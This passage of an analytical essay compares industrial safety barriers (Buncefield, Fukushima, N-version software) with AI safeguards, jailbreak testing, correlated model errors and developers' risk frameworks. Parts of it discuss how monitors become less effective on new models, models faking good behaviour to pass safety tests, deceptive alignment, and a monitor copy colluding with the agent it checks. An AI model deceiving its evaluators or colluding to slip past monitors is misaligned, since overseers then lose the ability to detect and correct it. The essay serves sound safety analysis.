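| Time lost to closed accounts | Second red team | Measured, with a judged correction for illegal methods |
| Chance of success with the unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities | Judged from measurements |
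| Number of requests a novice would make per day | Experts, using the same tests | Judged from measurements |
| Chance of success without any assistant | Experts | Judged |
| Number of attempts per year | Experts | Judged |
| How long novices persist | Experts | Judged |
| Damage per success | Experts | Judged |

Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. They say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The assumption that the number of attempts per year is fixed may be hard to make conservative, because an assistant that makes success more likely could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. A developer that keeps overstating the risk may also raise false alarms and restrict a model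 for no good reason.

The uplift model is still useful where the judgements are weak, because the developer has to write them down. A critic can then change the number of persistent novices from 20 to 40 and see whether the conclusion changes from acceptable to unacceptable. If it does, the dispute is about how long novices persist, and more red-teaming will not settle it.

### Responding after release

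A safeguard that passes its tests before release may weaken once many more people are looking for ways around it. The hypothetical developer therefore releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps the red team working throughout deployment, and corrects the deployment within a month if the estimate is heading above the threshold. In an extreme case, it restricts access.

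Clymer and colleagues test the one-month limit by simulating a complete failure of the safeguards at a chosen moment. Every attempt already under way then continues as if the assistant had no protection. With the example's parameters, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attempts take a long time, so a month is fast enough. A month would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause within a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

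The evidence that the developer will act within a month is the policy itself. In the terms used for Buncefield, this response has been specified but nobody has yet shown that it works. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release. A drill in which staff find, fix and retest a planted weakness would be better evidence, particularly if they don't know the date in advance.

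The argument follows the *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Clymer and colleagues apply its five steps: the developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, evaluates them before deployment, evaluates them again during deployment, and combines the results into a case. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the worked example as one possible route to a release decision, and the Institute expects developers to adapt it to their own risks.

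### What published tests have found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published at the end of 2025, draws on two years of testing. The UK government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. But the time the Institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

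*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), which describes the Institute's work, reports that getting around the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A single score for a whole model would hide that difference. Scores for general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. This suggests that developers need to work on safeguards directly, since a more capable model won't automatically have stronger ones.

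A developer needs to measure how long each evasion method keeps working, as well as how long it takes to find. A novice who is prepared to spend months can easily spare seven hours to find a method that works for every request. But if the developer's daily updates defeat each method, and finding a new one always takes seven hours, a novice who needs answers on 30 different days would have to spend 210 hours on evasion. The Institute's testers are specialists, so a novice working alone would probably take longer, though one who can copy a published method might need almost no time.

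*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a later comparison by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, found that the financial cost of reliably defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold across four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Attacks succeeded against both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

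For the two stronger models, $14,000 is a lower limit that applies to the attacks FAR.AI tried. It is a good result, but the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case may have up to $30,000, so that figure alone would not put misuse beyond the novice's means. The figures also varied across the four models, so a developer cannot rely on a competitor's results, even if both companies list the same kinds of safeguard.

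### How performance changes

A barrier that is idle most of the time can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a shut-off breaks at random about once in ten years, and staff test it every month and repair it immediately. On average, each fault lasts half a month before a test reveals it. The shut-off is therefore out of order about one day in 240, so its probability of failure on demand is roughly one in 240. If staff test the same shut-off only once a year, each fault lasts six months on average, and the probability rises to about one in 20.

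Known faults can matter more than hidden ones. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, people at Buncefield knew by the first week of April 2004 that the earlier high-level switch on Tank 912 was not working. The tank stayed in use without a new switch until 1 July. Another busy petrol tank had operated for at least nine months without such a switch. If a barrier is missing for three months of a year, its average probability of failure on demand for that year is at least 25 per cent, even if it works perfectly for the other nine months.

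The demand on a barrier can also grow. The amount of fuel passing through the depot had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and a significant part of the increase came after a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002. Supervisors had less spare space in the tanks and sometimes let the level rise past the high alarm. Sklet reproduces a requirement that changes to the main system must not exceed a barrier's capacity.

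A classifier can become less effective as users discover and share ways around it. The risk can also rise while the classifier performs as well as before. In the uplift example, suppose a more capable model without safeguards doubles a novice's chance of success after 30 days from 2 to 4 per cent. If the safeguards cause the same delay as before, the novice reaches the 4 per cent chance after 90 days. Expected successes rise from 0.4 to 0.8 a year, and the uplift triples from 0.2 to 0.6. A developer that carried over the old safety case because its safeguards had not changed would miss this increase.

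A barrier that relies on observing a model can also become less effective when a new model is introduced. The AI Security Institute's May 2026 report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, examines how well present methods of oversight would still work as AI systems become more capable. OpenAI, for example, has reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor. Suppose that a monitor missed five of 100 planted examples of bad behaviour by an old model and misses 20 of 100 by a new one. Its probability of failure on demand has risen fourfold, although the monitor itself hasn't changed. It may also raise fewer alerts, which staff could mistake for better behaviour. To tell the difference, they need to repeat the test with the new model, since results from the old one no longer apply.

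Clymer and colleagues' argument has a similar weak point. It relies partly on the claim that language models do not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That claim is about 2025 models, so a developer would have to check it again for each more capable successor.

A safety case can name in advance the observations that should reopen it. For the tank and the AI assistant, these would include:

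- a barrier that fails in a test or in use, including one that staff quickly put right
- a barrier that is out of service for longer than the calculation allows
- a faster pump, a more capable model or any other change that alters the demand
- a new method of evasion, or a fall in the time or money that evasion takes
- a repair or update that takes longer than the safety case assumed
- a drop in alerts that nobody can explain

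Several such signs were visible at Buncefield before the explosion. The gauge had been sticking, the joints had been leaking, and one supervisor had asked for a back-up high-level switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable.

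## Whether barriers fail together

Testing a barrier shows how often that barrier fails. For the tank, an analyst also needs to know how often the operator fails to respond, the shut-off fails and the wall leaks, all during the same overfill. The earlier calculation multiplied the three separate figures, which works only if the barriers are independent, meaning that one failing does not change the chance that another fails.

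A more general rule holds whether or not they are independent:

chance that both fail = chance that A fails × chance that B fails when A has failed

If the alarm and the shut-off each fail one time in ten, and the shut-off's failure rate is the same when the alarm has failed, both fail together one time in 100. If the shut-off fails more often when the alarm has failed, both fail together more often than that. For a third barrier, the analyst needs to know how often it fails when the other two have both failed.

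### A shared level sensor

If the alarm, which here includes the operator's response, and the shut-off are independent, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Now suppose that a single level sensor drives both, and that it is faulty in 3 per cent of overfills. Each barrier still fails with probability 0.1, and the sensor accounts for 0.03 of that. The other 0.07 comes from separate causes, such as an operator who is out of the room or a valve that jams. When the sensor works, which is 97 per cent of the time, each barrier fails with probability 0.07 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.072. If the separate causes are independent of one another:

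chance that both fail = 0.03 + (0.97 × 0.072 × 0.072) ≈ 0.03 + 0.005 = 0.035

The sensor causes less than a third of each barrier's failures but about six in seven of their joint failures. When the alarm has failed, the shut-off now fails 35 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. The separate test records would not show this, because each barrier still fails 10 per cent of the time.

The table adds the wall, which fails one time in ten independently of the rest, and assumes one overfill every ten years.

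| Arrangement | Chance that every barrier before the wall fails | Average time between escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and shut-off with separate sensors | 0.01 | 10,000 years |
| Alarm and shut-off with one shared sensor | 0.035 | About 2,900 years |
| The same, plus another shut-off on the shared sensor | 0.030 | About 3,300 years |
| Alarm and shut-off with a shared sensor that is faulty a tenth as often | 0.008 | About 12,000 years |

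The extra shut-off helps little, because the figure cannot fall below 0.03 however many barriers rely on that sensor. Improving the sensor lowers the figure far more, even though it adds no barrier.

### Redundancy, diversity and independence

A system has redundancy if it has more than one means of doing the same job, and diversity if those means work in different ways. Neither guarantees that the means will fail independently. Two identical sensors provide redundancy, but the same design error could stop both. A float gauge and a radar gauge are diverse as well as redundant, but a single power cut could disable both.

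At Buncefield, the gauge and the high-level switch were separate devices that did not rely on each other's signals. But the same contractor worked on both, and both were out of action on the same night. An analyst who looks only for shared components would miss that link, along with any cause outside the equipment, such as fire or floodwater.

### The flood at Fukushima Daiichi

Cooling the reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant required electricity from the grid, diesel generators or, for some equipment, batteries. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the grid. *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a report by the US National Research Council, describes what happened next. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and the diesel generators started within about a minute. About 41 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami reached the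 plant and damaged generators, pumps, batteries and the panels that distribute power. Five of the six units lost alternating current within five minutes, and three of those soon lost battery power too. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 later melted.

The power supplies were redundant and diverse, but the same water could reach much of the equipment. Testing the generators one at a time would not have exposed this problem, since they had just started as designed when they were needed after the earthquake.

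In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concludes that the flood caused common-cause failures at three levels of defence in depth: the equipment for normal operation, the equipment for recovering from a disturbance, and the safety systems for controlling an accident. A fourth level, meant to limit a severe accident, was also unavailable because the operators had lost their power, instruments and controls, and their procedures did not fit the situation.

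Unit 1 shows how one cause can disable a barrier and also hide the failure. The valves on its isolation condenser, a cooling system, closed automatically when the power failed. The power failure also blanked the instruments that would have shown that the valves were closed, and according to the National Research Council, the operators at first assumed that the condenser was working.

One generator at Unit 6 survived. It stood above the flood level and was air-cooled, so it did not need the plant's wrecked seawater pumps. It kept Unit 6 supplied and, once workers had finished a connection early the next morning, Unit 5 as well. Units 2 and 4 each had an air-cooled generator too but still lost power, so air cooling alone was not enough. Diversity among the generators helped only where it protected them from the effects of the flood. A generator from another manufacturer would not have helped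 if it stood in the same place and relied on the same flooded panels.

The same earthquake led to both the loss of the grid and the flood, so the two were not independent. An analyst who multiplied the yearly chance of losing the grid by the yearly chance of a flood would have treated their combination as a coincidence. Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, later examined why one of Unit 1's emergency power systems had failed. It blamed the flood, partly because the voltage disappeared at roughly the time water reached the turbine building.

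The plant's designers had allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. In 2009 the operator, TEPCO, raised its estimate to 6.1 metres and lifted some pump motors. But according to the IAEA, a trial calculation that TEPCO made between 2007 and 2009 had given about 15 metres, close to the height of the actual wave. TEPCO asked for further study of the method and took no interim measures. The calculation relied on a disputed model, so it was less decisive than it looks in hindsight. Still, TEPCO did not need to settle the exact height to protect the generators against flooding.

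### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

In N-version programming, several people write a program for the same task without consulting one another. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The versions are meant to act as independent barriers. Software does not wear out or get wet, but the method still depends on different programmers making different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.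 Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million randomly generated inputs and compared their answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

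Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The programmers had not copied from each other. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then involved programs from both universities.

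One suggested explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others. In an invented example, one input in ten is hard, and two programs never fail on easy inputs but each fails on half of the hard ones. Each program then fails on 5 per cent of all inputs, so multiplying their failure rates would give a joint failure rate of 0.25 per cent. But even if the programs fail independently of each other on the hard inputs, both fail on a quarter of them, which is 2.5 per cent of all inputs and ten times the multiplied figure.

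### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped to develop the method, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. In their own study of six programs, they had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair of faults.

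Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments that had published failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because different faults can also make programs fail on the same input and so cause a wrong vote. The critics had not tested their six programs for independence. A NASA-led group under David Eckhardt did test 20 programs for independence, and reported the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, this group, which included one of the critics, reached the same conclusion as they had.

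The critics had a point about scale, and the original paper had already said that the result might not extend to other programs. A better process might also reduce shared mistakes. But multiplying failure rates requires evidence that the failures are independent, and the critics offered only a conjecture.

That evidence takes a very large number of tests to gather. If two barriers each fail one time in 1,000, about 3,000 tests without a failure would support each figure. Showing directly that they fail together no more than one time in a million takes about three million joint tests. The targets can be stricter still for software on which lives depend, and Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels. An engineer therefore has to use the design to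 argue that the failures are independent, by looking for shared causes and removing them.

### When one AI model checks another

The cost of writing several versions of a program used to limit the method's use. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs so cheap to write. Voting among those versions will help only as far as the models make different mistakes. The same condition applies when an AI developer uses one model to check another.

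Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other, Helm, covering 71. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. On Helm, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas choosing at random among each question's three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On the larger leaderboard, the average was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

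After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often on Helm than models from different companies. Choosing a checker from another company would therefore remove only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A stronger checker may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them with the model it checks.

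In one respect, these percentages overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than chance. Errors in the answer key would also inflate the percentages, because two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing a mistake. Such errors could explain part of the pattern among the most accurate models.

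A developer also needs to know how often both models are wrong, which the measure leaves out. In a hypothetical case, a model gets 100 questions wrong and a checker gets 40 of those wrong too. The checker misses an error whenever its wrong answer matches the model's. If 60 per cent of the 40 match, it misses 24 errors, compared with about 13 if the wrong answers matched only by chance.

Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judging model gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them down when they were right and it was wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend correcting for this by checking each judge's answers against known correct ones.

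In their simulation of hiring, twenty firms each invited the top quarter of applicants to interview. Random, independent choices would have left only 0.3 per cent of applicants rejected by every firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, every firm rejected about 20 per cent of applicants. Some of that agreement may be justified, since some applicants probably suited none of the jobs, but the firms' screens were clearly not independent.

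Checking safety is a different task from answering a quiz, so a developer can't simply apply these figures to a monitor. The developer can measure the overlap by running the second barrier on the cases that got past the first. Suppose a classifier misses 50 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and a monitor also misses 5 per cent of the full set. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.25 per cent. But if the monitor misses 20 of the 50 requests that the classifier missed, the true rate is 2 per cent. This result applies only to the kinds of request in the test, and attackers will look for requests that defeat both barriers, so the red team should also attack the two together.

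### Training methods with the same weaknesses

A test of this kind needs examples of failure, which nobody has for future models. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) instead take seven alignment techniques, which are ways of making an AI system behave as its developers intend, and reason about which of seven conditions could undermine each one.

The table gives their assessment of five of the techniques:

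- In human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. AI feedback replaces some or all of the human ratings with another model's.
- In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside the model that go with concepts such as honesty, and alters them.

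| Condition that could undermine the technique | Human feedback | AI feedback and weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept extra cost or weaker performance | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Capability grows very far or very suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model becomes deceptively aligned early in training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
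| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad bad behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Behaviour learned in training changes dangerously in new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven weaknesses. A developer that used all three would still have little protection if, for instance, the model learned to deceive during training. Debate and representation engineering have only one weakness in common, so Dung and Mai see promise in combining them, though they add that nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice. The two remaining techniques have fewer of these weaknesses, but companies might not use them because of their high cost or a large loss in performance.

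Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the table contains judgements, not measurements. "Yes" means only that the condition creates a real chance of failure, so two techniques with the same "yes" won't necessarily always fail together. But like the hard inputs in the earlier example, the condition raises the chance of failure for both at once, so multiplying their average failure rates would underestimate the chance that both fail.

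Collusion makes it especially hard to check whether barriers will fail together. A fault in a shared sensor disables two barriers by accident, whereas a colluding model would deliberately let another model's bad behaviour through. In the control scheme Mylius analysed, one monitor was a second copy of the untrusted agent. That copy could perform well in tests on ordinary mistakes, but the results would give little evidence of whether it would report the other copy.

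### How much partly dependent barriers are worth

A second barrier still helps even when it can fail together with the first. In the tank example, the alarm alone fails 10% of the time. Adding a shut-off on the same sensor reduces this to 3.5%, so about a third as many overfills get through. With separate sensors, a tenth as many would get through.

Knight and Leveson's figures for their programs show the same thing. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. When three programs voted, the majority failed on about 40. If all three had failed independently at the average rate, the majority would have failed on only one or two (3 × 0.0007² × 1,000,000 ≈ 1.5). Voting cut failures by a factor of about 17, whereas an analyst who assumed independence would have predicted a factor of nearly 500.

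Companies that appeal to defence in depth, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can therefore reasonably expect some benefit from adding layers. Dung and Mai illustrate how uncertain the size of that benefit can be, using ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincided. After Fukushima, the IAEA still supported defence in depth, but called for more independence between the levels and better protection against hazards that threaten several of them.

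Two barriers cannot both fail more often than the more reliable one fails alone, provided that adding one does not make the other worse. This limit holds however the barriers depend on each other, and for the alarm and the shut-off it is 0.1. The joint failure rate could even be below 0.01 if each barrier works best where the other is weak. For example, a classifier that misses only coded messages and another that misses only rare languages would both fail only on a coded message in a rare language. An analyst who claims any figure below 0.1 has to explain what the barriers share and how often it fails.

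## How much protection is enough

The tank's barriers let petrol escape about once in 10,000 years if the alarm and the shut-off have separate sensors, and about once in 2,900 years if they share one. To judge whether the tank has enough protection, an analyst also needs to know how often an escape would be tolerable. A risk criterion sets this limit on the remaining risk. Without one, "sufficient" has no definite meaning, and two analysts who agree on how every valve and sensor performs can still disagree about whether the protection is enough.

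A criterion has to specify a harm, a frequency and what the limit applies to, such as "no more than one escape beyond the wall per tank in 100,000 years". "Acceptably few spills" specifies only the harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or estimates a risk. The order matters because someone who has already estimated one escape in 10,000 years will be tempted to decide that this rate is tolerable.

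### Layer of protection analysis

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method from the process industries, an analyst considers one cause and one harmful outcome at a time. They multiply the frequency of the cause by each independent barrier's probability of failure on demand, then compare the result with the criterion. For overlong deliveries, with separate sensors, the multiplication gives the earlier figure of one escape in 10,000 years.

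If the depot's limit is one escape in 100,000 years, the risk is ten times too high. One more independent barrier that fails at most one time in ten would bring it within the limit.

With the shared sensor, the risk is about 35 times too high. An extra barrier would need its own sensor and could fail no more than about 3 per cent of the time. An analyst who applies LOPA strictly would count only the alarm or the shut-off, not both, because they share a sensor. That gives one escape in 1,000 years, which is 100 times the limit rather than 35. The strict rule overstates the risk here, but analysts can apply it without knowing how often the sensor fails.

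In the European variant that de Dianous and Fiévez (2006) describe in *ARAMIS project*, analysts first draw every major accident as if no barrier worked. They then add the barriers the site has, leaving out any that are ineffective or too slow for that accident. Each remaining barrier has a level of confidence, and each level divides the accident's frequency by ten. The tank needs four levels in all and has three barriers at level 1. The analysts then rate the control of each scenario as sufficient, insufficient or unacceptable.

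That classification depends on severity as well as frequency. The tank's wall contains a spill about once in 1,100 years, and it leaks and lets petrol escape once in 10,000 years. De Dianous and Fiévez keep both outcomes in the diagram for barriers that limit harm, since a contained spill may be tolerable at a frequency far too high for an escape.

Analysts using LOPA assess one scenario at a time, so they can bring one within the limit while the tank's total risk remains well above it. For example, escapes through the rusting floor are 200 times as frequent as the limit allows. Even if ten scenarios each just met the limit, together they would add up to one escape in 10,000 years, ten times as often as the limit allows.

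The verdict can also be more precise than the inputs justify. Someone who lowered each of the three assumed failure rates from 10 to 4.6 per cent would reach a calculated rate of one escape in 100,000 years without changing the tank. An inspector could reasonably ask for evidence of the lower rates, which would require about 65 tests of each barrier without a failure.

Even when the figures are right, a fixed limit gives an operator who has met it no further reason to improve, however cheap the next improvement would be.

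### As low as reasonably practicable

Under British safety law, operators must reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case brought after a miner died when part of a mine roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An operator may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so it must still take a precaution when the sacrifice is only somewhat greater than the benefit.

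Suppose an escape from the tank would cause £100 million of harm, including injuries and deaths, and the tank has 30 years of use left. A barrier that cuts escapes from one in 10,000 years to one in 100,000 prevents 0.00009 escapes a year, which is worth £270,000 over 30 years. A further barrier that cuts escapes from one in 100,000 years to one in a million is worth a tenth as much. The table leaves out any discount for harm far in the future.

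| Proposed barrier | Harm avoided | Cost | Under a fixed limit of one in 100,000 years | Under ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 years | £270,000 | £200,000 | Install it | Install it |
| The same | £270,000 | £400,000 | Install it | Probably install it |
| The same | £270,000 | £10 million | Install it or stop using the tank | Probably leave it out |
| From one in 100,000 to one in a million years | £27,000 | £10,000 | Leave it out | Install it |

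The two "probably" entries reflect the main objection to ALARP: nobody has fixed the point at which costs become grossly disproportionate to benefits. HSE has published no formula for it. The operator usually supplies the estimates of both, and has a reason to overstate the costs and understate the benefits. The rule can also protect people unequally, because a town beside a depot that is expensive to improve may have to live with a higher risk than a town beside one that is cheap to improve.

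If ALARP were the only test, a high enough cost could excuse almost any risk. HSE's guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) therefore combines it with fixed limits. It treats a yearly chance of death above about one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances, and a chance below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP applies mainly between those limits. If an escape from the tank would kill a particular neighbour one time in ten, that neighbour's risk is one in 100,000 a year, so the depot would have to keep looking for reasonable improvements.

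HSE often accepts established good practice as evidence that an operator has done enough, so a full calculation isn't needed. This works for fuel tanks because the industry has decades of experience with them. Frontier AI developers have much less established practice to cite.

### The standards of three AI developers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with what it calls High capability, such as one that could help a novice create a known biological threat. For Critical capability, the next level up, this requirement also applies during development. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, match safeguards to each one, choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, and assess the risk that remains.

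OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition doesn't cover frequency, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found it unclear what probability of such harm the company would accept. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it is very unclear what level of assurance the evidence would have to provide. The word "minimize" recalls the British rule, but OpenAI gives no test of gross disproportion and no numerical threshold at which it can stop reducing risk.

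A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers smaller disasters, including those with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to document why it accepts a risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The framework doesn't define "acceptable" with a number, but critics would have those specific conditions to check.

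The 2025 framework contained no safeguard standard for Critical capability, and OpenAI had committed to halt development of such a model until it specified one. In August 2026, early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical capability in cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had slowed training, was defining stronger security requirements and needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI was therefore writing part of the criterion when it already had the model, although Ziosi and colleagues place that work at the planning stage.

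OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was evaluating at each stage whether the combined protections were sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Judging the protections together is better than setting a separate pass mark for each, because barriers that pass individually can still fail together.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes critical capability levels at which a model could bring a "heightened risk of severe harm". Stelling and colleagues object that the company does not define those terms. For misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, Google DeepMind sets no explicit acceptance criteria because it regards the levels as exploratory. It does explain why it matches particular capabilities with particular levels of security. For example, thieves who obtained a sufficiently capable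 model might use it to develop more powerful ones. Readers can therefore see why more capable models need more security, but they have no way to check whether the security is sufficient.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its approach. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 2.2 of its policy, which Stelling and colleagues assessed, set a comparatively specific standard for one level. It required that people with realistic access and resources be "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophe compared with other available tools. "Highly unlikely" and "greatly" are still matters of judgement, but a red team could design a test around this standard.

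Anthropic released version 3.0 of its scaling policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, provides for regular Risk Reports with external review and includes an appendix on competitor-related commitments. Outsiders can learn from a Risk Report how large Anthropic thinks the risk is, but under the earlier pledge they could also predict what the company would do if its safeguards fell short.

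### Twelve frameworks compared

Stelling and colleagues at the AI safety organisation SaferAI scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for the highest possible standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

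Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI second with 33, and Google DeepMind fifth with 20. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would reach 54 per cent overall, but only 39 per cent in risk analysis, which includes setting a limit and showing that the risk stays below it.

One of several criteria that directly concern sufficiency is whether a company has justified its pairs of thresholds. Each pair matches a level of danger with the level of protection that should apply there, and the company has to show in advance that this protection would keep the residual risk within its tolerance.

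| What the company should provide | Best score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| A justification that its paired thresholds keep risk within tolerance | Google DeepMind, 50% | OpenAI and Meta 25%; six companies 10% or less |
| Proof that security against theft meets its threshold | Amazon, 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 25%; eight companies 10% or less |
| Proof that safeguards against misuse meet their threshold | Six companies, 25% | The other six scored lower |
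| Evidence that measures against loss of control meet their threshold | OpenAI, 50% | The other 11 companies 10% or less |
| A measurable threshold for misuse safeguards | 10% or less | No company scored higher |

A company can score 50 per cent without being halfway to a proof. Google DeepMind earned its 50 per cent by linking security levels to threats, but received only 10 per cent for defining the tolerance that those levels are supposed to meet. Amazon earned its 50 per cent for using formal methods (mathematical checks) on some of its security. Those checks may be strong evidence about the parts they cover, but the rest needs other evidence.

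Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and say they assessed written commitments, so a careful company with a vague document could score badly. A company could also score well for setting a threshold much too high. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Readers can check the published reasoning for favouritism, but the conflict of interest remains. The scores are better evidence that outsiders cannot verify from these documents whether the barriers are sufficient than that the barriers are inadequate. Anthropic's result predates version 3.0 of its policy.

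### Whether rare AI harms can have a numerical limit

Stelling and colleagues want developers to state the maximum risk they will accept as a probability and a severity. They argue that a developer without such a limit still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders can neither dispute this implicit limit nor notice if it loosens. None of the 12 companies had stated a limit in that form. Some had defined a harm but not the highest probability of it they would accept. xAI, for example, set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse.

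Regulators have set limits for disasters of about this size. HSE's 2001 guidance proposes treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. That figure applies to a single major installation, so a developer could not simply copy it for a model used all over the world. But it shows that a public body can set a numerical limit on the risk of a catastrophe without a long record of past ones.

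The harder objection is that, once someone has chosen a number, it is difficult to confirm that a model meets it. By the rule of three, confirming from experience alone that a model causes a catastrophe no more than once in 100,000 years would take about 300,000 years of use without one. Engineers don't observe a fuel tank for that long either. They test the alarm and the valve, then combine the results. De Dianous and Fiévez built their method this way partly because the published accident frequencies were crude. The figures averaged together different plants and substances, and did not make clear which safety systems those plants had.

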